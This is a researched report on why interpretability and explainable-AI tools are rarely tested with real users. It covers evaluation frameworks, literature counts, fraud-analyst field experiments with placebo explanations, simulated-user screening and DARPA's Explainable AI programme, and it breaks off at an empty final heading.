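# Shared testbeds for trying interpretability tools on real problems with real users

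## Why interpretability tools are rarely tested on real users

An interpretability tool, also called an explanation method, is a technique that shows people how or why an AI model produced an output, or what the model represents internally. Much of the field that builds these tools is called explainable AI, or XAI. An engineer might use one to find a bug in a model, a loan officer to decide whether to override a score, and a rejected applicant to learn what to change. Finding out whether a tool helps these people requires watching them use it, which researchers seldom do.

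A shared testbed is one possible remedy. Organisations with real tasks, data and users (host organisations) would let several outside research groups run comparable tests under common rules, in settings where a wrong explanation does little harm. The case for building one depends on how rare tests with real users are now, and on whether tests that need fewer resources could be as informative.

### What a tool gives its user

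The most widely used tools are feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that supplies them to lenders. The lender's model computes a risk score from facts about an applicant, and the tool divides responsibility for that score among the facts. It uses Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory that treats the features as players on a team and the prediction as the team's winnings. Each feature gets credit for its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice the software approximates. The result reads something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age", with a note of whether age raised or lowered the score.

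That looks clear enough, but we can't tell from it whether a loan officer who reads it catches more of the model's mistakes or just trusts the model more. It is also easy to misread the 55% as evidence that age has a causal effect on repayment, when it only describes the model's arithmetic.

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations, some of which did not yet use explanations. Where explanations were in use, their main readers were machine-learning engineers checking a model before release. In the lending case, loan officers could see the attributions but applicants could not. One insurer had tried a different tool, which finds the past customers whose records most influenced a prediction, because it hoped to show drivers how it priced people like them. The tool kept returning the same few outliers for everybody. Although it was computing what its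 designers had defined, the insurer learned only by trying it that it was useless for this purpose.

### Three levels of evaluation

Most discussion of how to test interpretability tools goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations by how closely they resemble real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, the people who do a job try the tool on that job or a close version of it. For example, doctors use a diagnostic tool to make diagnoses, and a tool that gives homework hints is judged by how students do on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task. This kind of test requires the most expert time and careful design, but it gives the most direct evidence that a tool does what it was built to do.

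Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people doing simplified tasks. Participants, usually lay people, might pick the better of two explanations, read an explanation and guess what the model will output (called forward simulation), or say which change to the input would flip the output. Lay participants are cheaper and far more numerous than specialists. The method suits general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand under time pressure, but it doesn't show whether the explanation improves anyone's work.

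Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects, so it needs no recruitment or ethics board approval. The researcher chooses a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, and scores the tool on it. The score means little unless earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this kind of evaluation for classes of model already validated in such experiments, for methods not yet mature enough to test on people, and for cases where a human experiment would be unethical.

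Doshi-Velez and Kim meant their levels of evaluation to inform one another. In a grid with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, each cell would record how well that method helped with that task. With enough cells filled in, researchers could work out which tasks have similar needs, and so which simpler tests predict which real results. But each cell requires a trial in a real application. In 2017 they therefore called for repositories of real problems, ideally linked to domain experts who had agreed to take paid work evaluating methods, which is most of the idea of a shared testbed.

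### How often researchers test with people

Two recent counts of how often explainable AI papers report tests with humans give very different figures. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic literature. They found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. A narrower search, which also required a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", returned 253. The team read those, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported some kind of test with humans.

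The figure is best treated as a minimum. Nobody checked the other 18,001 papers, so a tool tested on people counts as untested if its paper's title and abstract use none of the listed phrases. The printed search string pairs "human" or "user" with "experiment", "trial", "interview" and several similar words, but not with "study". The search would therefore have missed an abstract that mentions only a "user study", probably the most common phrase of all. Suh and colleagues allow for error and point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

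The other count comes from *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper. The team collected 617 explainability papers from recent editions of ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, and had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each one. The model classified 11% of the papers as claiming a user study with real humans and 77% as proposing a new explanation technique as their main contribution. The team compared 25 of the model's answers with their own and agreed on 88% of them. This check gives little support for the results on any single question, since a modest rate of false answers could change the 11% figure considerably.

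The two estimates differ partly because the teams counted different papers and identified user studies differently. Suh and colleagues started from 18,254 papers, which included anything in Scopus with the right vocabulary, and checked a paper only if it used a set phrase to describe testing with humans. Moshkovitz and colleagues started from a few hundred papers at selective conferences, all of which a language model had classified as mainly about explaining models, and accepted any statement that a user study had been run, however it was worded. The choice of venue also affects the result. When Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the count on 2025 papers from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference, the share reporting a user study rose to between 19% and 20%. They left out human–computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common. An earlier review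 of 300 papers by Nauta and colleagues, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five evaluated with users. For papers at the big AI conferences, a tenth to a fifth is probably a better guess than under 1%.

Neither count separates out application-grounded tests, the kind that matter most for a testbed. A study in which radiologists read scans with the tool and one in which students click through a quiz both count as human evaluation. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues report on, 13 did not give the number of participants, many relied on college students, and some had only two or three domain experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable. Tests with the intended users on the intended task must therefore be a small part of the already small share of papers that include human evaluation.

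Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods. About 70% were academics, so the survey does not represent industry. Asked about the difficulties they had met, 15 people (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only four had run a user study. Yet about three quarters said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small, and people who liked the tools may have been more likely to reply, but it is still concerning that most respondents found the tools helpful when nearly half did not know how to check the explanations.

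### Why a simplified task can mislead

The shortage of real tests would not matter much if simplified tasks produced the same results as real ones. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two directly, using the same material in both.

The study used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its inductive explanations showed four other plates that it classed as similar and left the viewer to draw the conclusion. Its deductive explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised, so an alert viewer might notice that it had mistaken beets for bacon.

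In the proxy experiment, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The team recruited 200 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 183 for the analysis. In the other experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves. Some had no AI, some saw only its recommendation, and some saw its recommendation with an explanation, in one style for half the plates and in the other style for the rest.

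People who were predicting the AI trusted and preferred the example plates, while people making their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. But the people making their own decisions spotted the AI's errors better with the example plates. A design team that ran only the proxy task would have been wrong about what users would want. If the team had run the real task but only asked for opinions, it would have picked the explanation with which people missed more mistakes.

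Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to attention. A proxy task asks questions about the AI, so people have to study it. People making a decision can skim or ignore the explanation, and they often do because thinking takes effort. In a third study, even asking participants to think aloud seemed to make them work harder than they normally would.

The lunch experiment shows that a proxy can mislead, but not how often. Participants made the decisions themselves in the "actual" task, but the AI was simulated and their answers had no consequences. Still, if results differ between two versions of the same online quiz, they probably also differ between a quiz and a workplace. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) supports this with a more realistic version of an earlier experiment that had more favourable results. In the more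 realistic version, explanations gave professional fraud analysts no added benefit.

### What stands in the way

Career incentives partly explain why interpretability tools are rarely tested on real users. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that conferences accept interpretability papers on the novelty of the method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to beat the published scores on an established benchmark, which gives authors quick feedback and a result to report. Interpretability has few such benchmarks. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who marked the work as not actionable enough.

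Suitable participants are also expensive. Buçinca and colleagues paid their crowd workers $2 each for a task that took seven minutes on average, so 200 people cost about $400 before fees. Doctors and social workers are busy with their caseloads, and researchers can't recruit them by the hundred through an online marketplace. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues build models with government agencies and non-profits. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), they concede that domain users' time is scarce but regard substitutes as nearly worthless for testing explanations. Such a test has to show how an explanation combines with what the user already knows about the job, and crowd workers know nothing about it. A shared testbed could plausibly reduce the cost, since a host that recruits a panel of experts once can offer it to several research groups.

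Closed model weights are a barrier for only some tools. Many feature attribution methods only require varying the inputs and observing the outputs, so they work on models whose weights are private. Tools that look inside a model need its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input). Orgad and colleagues note that worry about the most powerful models motivates much of this research, but the companies that own those models mostly keep the weights private.

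Privacy makes testing harder because the most realistic records are about patients, borrowers or pupils. Explanations can also leak private data. A tool that justifies a prediction by pointing to similar past cases reveals something about those cases, and Bhatt and colleagues report a concern that some explanations could help an attacker reconstruct private information from the model.

People in the field have known most of this for years. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues held a day-long workshop with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, civil-society groups, universities and others, and described it in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020). Of the 33 participants, 15 developed machine-learning systems, nine were policymakers, six were legal experts and three were designers. The participants wanted explanations to be rigorously evaluated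 with people, which had rarely been done at the time. Those who knew healthcare thought that American and European rules on medical data made explanations that drew on training records unlikely to be used there. A participant from a financial institution said that data scientists would consider explainability only when they had to. Orgad and colleagues made much the same complaint about incentives six years later.

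### The objection from basic science

Some researchers reject usefulness as the standard for interpretability research. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, argued this at a NeurIPS workshop and then in an essay, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). As Orgad and colleagues summarise his position, nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to practical insights, so research should follow curiosity. If he is right, funding only work that helps users such as loan officers this year may leave out the research that would have mattered most later.

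Bau was answering *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which urges researchers to tie each project to a meaningful goal and to a task that gives empirical feedback. The post calls such a task a "proxy task", meaning a concrete check such as uncovering a model's hidden goal, not a simplified version of somebody's job. The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Nanda and colleagues accept exploratory projects as long as they eventually include an empirical check, because it is easy to do research that only feels like progress. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends deep theory by comparing it to the use of genetics in epidemiology, but in the same passage he also asks researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of toy problems chosen to show off a method.

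Orgad and colleagues reply that they want usefulness tracked across the field but don't demand it of every paper. They also argue that when someone acts on a finding about a model and the action works, that is evidence that the finding describes the model and is not an artefact of the analysis, an argument that should appeal to basic scientists. Moshkovitz and colleagues sensibly aim their criticism mainly at methods that claim to be useful to somebody, and exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding.

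The objection is a sound defence of work that claims only to increase understanding, but not of a paper whose abstract says the work will help clinicians. That is an empirical claim, and curiosity about how models work doesn't justify leaving it untested.

### What a real test requires

Amarasinghe and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on public policy, say a complete evaluation needs a real problem with a defined goal, real data, and real users. In one of their examples, a city has the staff to inspect only some of its homes for lead. If 5% of all homes have a hazard, and 30% of the homes a model picks have one, inspectors using the model find hazards at six times the rate of random inspection, but 70% of their visits are still to homes without one. The goal is to raise that 30% within the number of visits the city can make, so an explanation is useful if it helps inspectors rule out homes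 without hazards. The data must be the city's own, because tidy or synthetic data could make a tool look better than it is, and the users must be the people who decide which homes to inspect.

They reviewed the few practical studies that existed and found that each lacked at least one of the three elements, or a well-designed user study to bring them together. In the 2022 paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues made that last requirement an explicit fourth element, a sound way of isolating what the explanation itself contributed. Their example is a study in which five anaesthetists looked for the risk of low blood oxygen in past surgical records. The doctors did better with a system that showed both a risk score and an explanation than unaided. No group saw the score alone, so there is no way to tell from the study how much, if anything, the explanation added.

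For any organisation that might host such tests, these requirements and the barriers to meeting them lead to four questions:

- Who are the users, and is the task one they would be doing anyway?
- What could go wrong if an explanation misleads them? The safest hosts are those where the harm would be small, quickly noticed and reversible.
- Who is admitted? A company that tests its own tool on its own staff may learn a lot, but outsiders cannot compare their tools with it.
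- Who controls the results, and can the host stop researchers from publishing a finding that it dislikes?

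## Field tests with fraud analysts

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts come close to meeting all the requirements for a real test. Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, ran the first and worked with Carnegie Mellon University on the second. Both experiments used a merchant's past transactions and the model the merchant relied on at the time. They still reached different conclusions about what helps an analyst, probably mostly because the teams set up the tests differently.

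### The analysts' task

A model scores the payment for each order placed with the merchant from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the second experiment, the system automatically approved payments that scored under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those above 617 (another 3.2%). Analysts reviewed the payments in between, plus some that the merchant's own rules flagged. They could see the addresses, the items, the location of the customer's internet connection and the card's history. On live cases they could approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who might contact the customer.

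Analysts therefore mostly see the cases the model is least sure about, which makes it hard for an explanation of the model to help them. But fraud review is a safe place to experiment. Both teams used transactions from autumn 2019 with known outcomes, so an analyst's mistake in the study couldn't cost the merchant anything.

### The first experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three analysts judge 1,300 transactions. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the transaction data. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation, with 300 transactions for each of three explanation methods.

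All three methods were feature attributions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a transaction, records how the model scores each one, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP computes Shapley values, here using TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree-based models. TreeInterpreter follows the transaction down each tree and credits each feature with the changes in score at the branches that use it. With each method, the screen listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the fraud score and green if they lowered it.

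With the data alone, analysts got 62% of decisions right and took about 60 seconds on each. Adding the score cut the time to 45 seconds but lowered accuracy to 51%. Half of the transactions in the sample were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been about as accurate. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%, depending on the method.

There is only weak evidence that explanations restored some of the accuracy analysts lost when they saw the score. The loss was statistically significant at the team's fairly lenient threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08), but the recovery was not. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain from explanations as statistically significant, which contradicts what Jesus and colleagues themselves report.

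The methods also gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their listed features. One feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations, which limits their use for telling payments apart. Analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly.

### The second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues went back to the same merchant and the same three analysts, and showed each analyst transactions that he or she had not seen before. They made the experiment more like the job:

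- They cut the proportion of fraud from an artificial 50% to 15%, the actual rate among the payments that analysts review.
- They let analysts escalate a payment as well as approve or decline it.
- They used 500 transactions in every arm.
- They added two placebo arms. In one, the "explanation" listed six features picked at random. In the other, it listed trivia such as the seconds on the timestamp or the last two digits of the internet address. If analysts do as well with these as with a real explanation, its content isn't helping them.
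- They judged decisions mainly by money instead of accuracy.

The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost to wrong decisions divided by the revenue that perfect decisions would bring in. When an analyst approves a legitimate $100 order, the merchant gains $100 now and, on the team's estimate, another $300 from the customer's later purchases. Blocking that order costs $80 on average, made up of $50 for the even chance of losing the sale and $30 for the one-in-ten chance of losing all the customer's future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which covers the lost goods, the card processor's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The team counted escalated payments as correct but added ten minutes to their decision time.

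Some of these weights are guesses, informed by sales records and the analysts' advice. The team tried many other combinations, and none produced a significant difference in regret between any two arms.

| What analysts saw | First experiment: accuracy | First: seconds | Second experiment: accuracy | Second: seconds | Second: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
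| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time the score helped analysts, who decided almost 30 seconds faster with it, escalated fewer than half as many payments, and were more accurate. Explanations did not measurably improve the quality of decisions, and the placebos did about as well as the real methods. SHAP and TreeInterpreter each slowed analysts by around 15 seconds.

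Real explanations made the analysts feel more confident but didn't change how well they did the job. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, and between 27% and 36% of the time with a real explanation. They also rated the information as much poorer when they got a placebo, so they could tell good explanations from bad ones.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst said that explanations that made no sense were easy to ignore, and that ignoring them saved time. Another checked every explanation against the data but expected to get faster as trust grew. Analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past, which none of the methods showed. They also said that in their real job they get regular feedback on their mistakes, which the experiment didn't provide. The explanations might therefore have done better in a longer trial.

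### How a change of design can reverse a verdict

Changing the fraud rate and the measure of success can reverse a ranking even if everybody behaves exactly as before. In the second experiment, analysts with the score alone caught 49.3% of frauds and wrongly blocked 12% of legitimate orders. With LIME added, they caught 38.7% and blocked 8%. Suppose they kept to those rates over 1,000 orders of $100 each, leaving escalation aside:

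| | Score alone | Score with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions if 50% of orders are fraudulent | 314 | 347 |
| Wrong decisions if 15% are fraudulent | 178 | 160 |
| Cost of those decisions at 15% | about $31,000 | about $33,000 |

In the balanced sample, where missing a fraud and blocking a good order count equally, analysts perform better with the score alone than with LIME because they catch more fraud. At the real rate, there are nearly six good orders for every fraudulent one, so LIME's lower rate of false alarms matters more and analysts are more accurate with LIME. But a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a blocked order of the same value, so analysts lose less money with the score alone.

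The differences between LIME and the score alone were not statistically significant, so this example doesn't justify rejecting LIME. It does show that accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. If 15% of the payments in a sample were fraudulent, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any arm of the experiment achieved.

Analysts also bring expectations about how common fraud is, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the balanced sample distorted their decisions. In the first experiment, analysts caught only 25% to 36% of frauds, as we might expect from people used to seeing far fewer. This could plausibly explain much of the disagreement. But the second team changed several things at once, and its analysts had already been through one experiment, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

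The second verdict is better supported than the first, but all three analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice could explain some of the speed they gained with the score. The placebos came last, when the analysts may already have learned to skip explanations altogether.

The measurements are also noisy. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, reanalysed the data and put regret with the score alone between 6.8% and 11.2%, at 90% confidence. The experiment could easily have failed to detect a tool that cut losses by a fifth. They also calculated how the fraud model would have done with no analyst. Its regret was 10.2% on the transactions in the TreeInterpreter arm and 16.4% on those in the LIME arm. LIME's poor result may therefore be partly due to its arm getting more expensive cases by chance. The experiment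 found no evidence that these explanations help, but it didn't rule out that they do.

### Screening methods before using experts' time

Three analysts can only test a few methods, and both teams picked popular ones. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) propose a workflow that reserves real users for the most promising candidates. Researchers first define a concrete task with people who know it, then choose methods to compare, including a baseline with no explanation. They start with tests that take few resources and move the methods that do well on to more demanding trials. One of the early stages uses simulated users instead of people.

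A simulated user, in Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, is a second machine-learning model, separate from the one that needs explaining. For fraud detection, the procedure would go like this:

1. Collect past transactions and put together exactly what an analyst would see for each: the data, the score and, say, a LIME explanation. Attach the right answer, fraud or not.
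2. Train the simulated user to predict the answer from that information.
3. Test it on transactions that it hasn't seen, then repeat the process with a different explanation method, and with none.

If the simulated user does much better with LIME than without it, LIME's output contains information useful for the task. A simulated user never skims or gets tired, so this result doesn't show whether a busy person would notice that information. The simulated user also lacks whatever an expert knows from outside the data.

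Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. One was to predict whether increasing a particular input would increase the model's output. Simulated users scored 99.7% with LIME and 60% to 65% with SHAP, a third method, or no explanation. Crowd workers, 20 for each condition, scored 69% with LIME and 41% to 49% otherwise. Another task was to spot models trained on data in which missing values had been replaced with an average. Simulated users scored 100% with SHAP and 76% with LIME, while people scored 67% and 48%. People scored much lower than simulated users, but large differences between methods in simulation also appeared with people. The best method for one task was a poor choice for another, which is a good reason to test methods on the task they will be used for.

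Martin and colleagues then tried simulated users on the Feedzai transactions. They found no significant difference between the three methods and the score alone, as with the real analysts. They suggest that running a simulation first could have prompted the team to look for better methods.

Matching a result of "no difference" is a weak test of the idea, however, because any sufficiently noisy measurement will do that.

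In the simulation, the best estimate of regret was lower with TreeInterpreter (7.1%) than with the fraud score alone (9.7%), but for the analysts it was higher (10.0% versus 9.2%). On single transactions, the simulated users predicted the analysts' choices no better than the fraud score did. Martin and colleagues say that simulation can't replace a study with real users.

The same research group also studied peer review, in which conference organisers match submitted papers to reviewers with the right expertise. They used a proxy task with crowd workers and no simulated users. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 271 people a short summary and three news articles, and asked which article the summary came from. A model scored how similar each article was to the summary. On the hard questions, the article it scored highest was the right one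 only a third of the time.

People who saw only the similarity scores got 46.6% of the hard questions right. Highlighting the words to which SHAP attributed the scores reduced this to 35.2%. A method built for the task, which highlighted the sentences in each article that best matched the summary, raised it to 58.6% and also saved time. Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights helped. Kim and colleagues point out that SHAP shows what affects the model's output, which may not be what a person needs to see. This is a particular problem when the model is usually wrong. The successful method doesn't explain the model, so a testbed limited to explanations would have missed the best tool. But matching news stories is very different from assigning reviewers, and the result still needs to be checked with the people who do that job.

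The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) also judged it unrealistic to replace human evaluation with simulated users, partly because simulations leave out cognitive biases. More recent work tries to model how people actually reason. *CoAX* (2026) does this for feature attributions, using 335 crowd workers who guessed an AI's decisions about wine, incomes and forests. The researchers excluded another 165 people, about a third of those who tried to take part, because they failed a comprehension check.

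### Fitting a test into the working day

The Feedzai analysts had to take time away from their regular work to join the study. Researchers at MIT had the same problem when they developed explanations for staff who screen reports of possible child abuse in a Colorado county. *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (Zytek, 2025) describes a year of work with 19 screeners and supervisors. A team of screeners spends five to ten minutes on a case, mostly going over the details, with only a minute or two for discussion, so any explanation has to be worth the time it takes to read. When the researchers later tested their displays in a simulated screening session, 13 of the 25 participants were child-welfare experts.

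Mistakes in this setting can be serious, so the researchers had screeners practise on past cases. That removed the risk to children but still took up the screeners' time, often outside working hours. In *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) draw three lessons from this project and a later one on wind turbines. The first is to work through "bridges", people inside the organisation who understand both the job and the model. In Colorado these were social scientists, who organised contact with the screeners and could try out a display before the screeners saw it. The second is to build the displays with software that is easy to reconfigure, because no single design suits every job and each design goes through several versions.

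The third lesson is to keep measuring success while the tool is in use, with figures that the organisation already collects. Zytek and colleagues planned to do this with the energy company ScottishPower Renewables, where a model predicts which wind turbines will wear out their brake pads. Engineers must decide whether to send technicians up a turbine, which is expensive and can be dangerous. Too many other things affect total downtime, the natural measure. Brake pads fail only about once a month across all the turbines, too rarely to show an effect in a short trial. The team leaned towards measuring the share of alerts that engineers chose to investigate, tracking it for one to three months and comparing it with similar periods in the past.

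This requires almost no extra work from users, which is an advantage. But a comparison with past periods can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the model, or of anything else that changed. Showing explanations for a random half of the alerts would address this with little added effort. The 2023 paper describes a plan and gives no results. Zytek's 2025 thesis evaluates the turbine displays in a simulated case study and leaves formal evaluation in deployment to future work.

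### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The Feedzai experiments are now old. They tested three ways of ranking features for a random forest on payments from 2019, and none of them could answer an analyst's follow-up question. The results remain relevant wherever people still use such rankings, but they provide little evidence about explanations that a language model writes or discusses with its user.

Several newer studies are relevant but don't settle the question. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), human-resources managers rated recruiting dashboards with and without explanations. Explanations improved the ratings mainly among managers who already knew a moderate amount about AI. The study tested the intended users, but it measured their opinions of the dashboards, and the fraud analysts' confidence showed how far opinion can differ from performance.

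*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model to accompany charts from SHAP, LIME and other methods. Its scenarios included credit risk and heart attacks, but the 128 participants came from an online recruitment site, and the researchers excluded anyone with a doctorate to keep out specialists. The study measured perceived understanding and perceived trust. Neither study measured decisions at work, so they neither confirm nor overturn the Feedzai results.

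### What one host cannot supply

The three fraud analysts were the partner organisation's entire staff for the task. With so few, Amarasinghe and colleagues had to randomise transactions instead of people, and couldn't study questions such as whether novices gain more from explanations than veterans do. A larger partner could solve this. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which randomly chose some of its customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent. The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats in 17 days. It tested the agent rather than explanations, but the same design could test an explanation on hundreds of people at once.

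Feedzai's result comes from one merchant, one model and a band of cases where the model is uncertain. Even Alibaba couldn't supply a second setting. A merchant with cheaper goods or less loyal customers would weigh the two kinds of error differently, and analysts who also saw the model's confident decisions might find its explanations more useful. Only a similar trial in another setting can show whether the result holds there.

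Outsiders also can't easily build on the work. Amarasinghe and colleagues withheld the merchant's name, and Jesus and colleagues obscured their example of an explanation to protect privacy. These precautions are reasonable for payment records, but a research group that wanted to try a fourth method on the same transactions would need permission from Feedzai and the merchant, and time from the same three analysts.

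## The DARPA explainable AI programme and shared study software

The fraud experiments were possible because Feedzai could offer a merchant's transactions and the time of three analysts. A research funder can instead require every team it pays to take the same tests. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, planned to do this in its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021.

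### DARPA's plan for common tests

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asked for AI systems that could explain themselves to the people who depend on them. One example was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm flagged some activity for investigation.

Teams could work on data analytics, autonomy, or both. In data analytics, a system would pick out events of interest from a large amount of multimedia data, and an analyst would decide which to report or pursue. In autonomy, a system would learn to carry out simulated missions, such as flying a drone. An operator would then review what it had done and why, and decide which tasks to give it in future.

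DARPA split the work into two phases. For the first 18 months, each team would test its system on a problem it had chosen itself. For the next 30 months, teams would work on common problems defined by a government evaluator. Developers could not bid for the evaluator's job, which the Naval Research Laboratory later took on. The common problems and separate evaluator were sensible precautions, because a team that chooses its own test can choose one that favours its method. DARPA told bidders in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that it wanted to avoid "a unique, tailored problem for each research project".

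The same document settles some practical questions that any shared testbed would face. Test users in the second phase would be subject experts of average ability with no special knowledge of AI. Each team would run its system on its own computers, and the evaluator would reach it through a web page and feed it data, so developers would not have to hand over their software. But the evaluator would have to send the data to the developer, which would rule out the arrangement for many hospitals and banks.

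DARPA chose 11 development teams, seven led by universities and four by companies or research institutes. Three teams worked on both autonomy and data analytics, three only on autonomy and five only on data analytics (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019). DARPA had told bidders to expect $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. At those rates, 11 teams would cost roughly $9 million to $22 million a year, far more than any other effort described so far.

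### A psychological model of explanation

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied what makes an explanation work for a person. Its model follows an explanation through several stages, each of which researchers can measure separately:

1. The user receives a recommendation and an explanation. Researchers can check the explanation against a list of criteria for good explanations, and ask whether the user finds it satisfying.
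2. The explanation changes the user's mental model, meaning his or her picture of how the system works. Researchers can test this by asking the user to predict what the system will do in a new situation.
3. A better mental model may help the user do the job better, which researchers can measure directly.
4. With experience, the user learns when to rely on the system and when not to.

Progress can stop at any stage. A user may like an explanation and still misunderstand the system, or understand the system well without doing the job any better.

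The Naval Research Laboratory turned this model into a template for the teams' experiments, with four conditions. People would use the new system with full explanations, partial explanations, or none. A control group would use a standard system that couldn't produce explanations. Comparing the new system with the standard one shows whether the developers gave up accuracy to make their model easier to explain, a trade-off that worried DARPA from the start.

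### What happened to the common problems

In November 2017, the plan still included common problems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of programme slides, lists candidates including answering questions about images and films, recognising activities in video, playing strategy games such as StarCraft II, and controlling simulated vehicles. In the schedule, teams refine their systems "against common problems" throughout the second phase, under the heading "Comparative Evaluations".

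By 2019, the commitment to common problems looked weaker. Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems. Their schedule calls the second phase "Government Evaluations" and no longer mentions common problems. The new wording allowed every team to take a different test, though some may still have shared one.

The variety of the projects probably made this hard to avoid. In the first phase, the Berkeley team worked on driving and StarCraft, a team at the University of Texas at Dallas inferred what people were doing in cooking videos, and Texas A&M analysed news and social media. An explanation that helps someone follow a strategy game has little in common with one that helps someone judge a news story. DARPA had deliberately funded a wide range of methods, which left fewer problems that all the teams could work on.

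### When explanations helped

Matt Turek of DARPA summarised the user studies in his July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He gives a total of 12,700 participants, far more than in any study discussed so far. About 10,800 of them, or 85%, worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Whether they also did better at the task depended on several things:

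- The task had to be hard enough for an explanation to be of use.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases.
- Explanations that took a lot of mental effort to interpret could make performance worse.

These conclusions are plausible, and the gap between preference and performance matches the fraud analysts' results. But the only report Turek cites for them covers the first phase, when teams set their own tests. He gives no effect sizes, and a prospective host can't use a list of general lessons to choose which tool to try.

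Some of the studies did use the intended experts. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists chest images together with examples explaining how an algorithm had classified the images for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's classification better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition, so they had evidently learned something about the algorithm. But predicting a model's output is a proxy task, since a radiologist's job is to diagnose the patient correctly.

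### What was left when the funding ended

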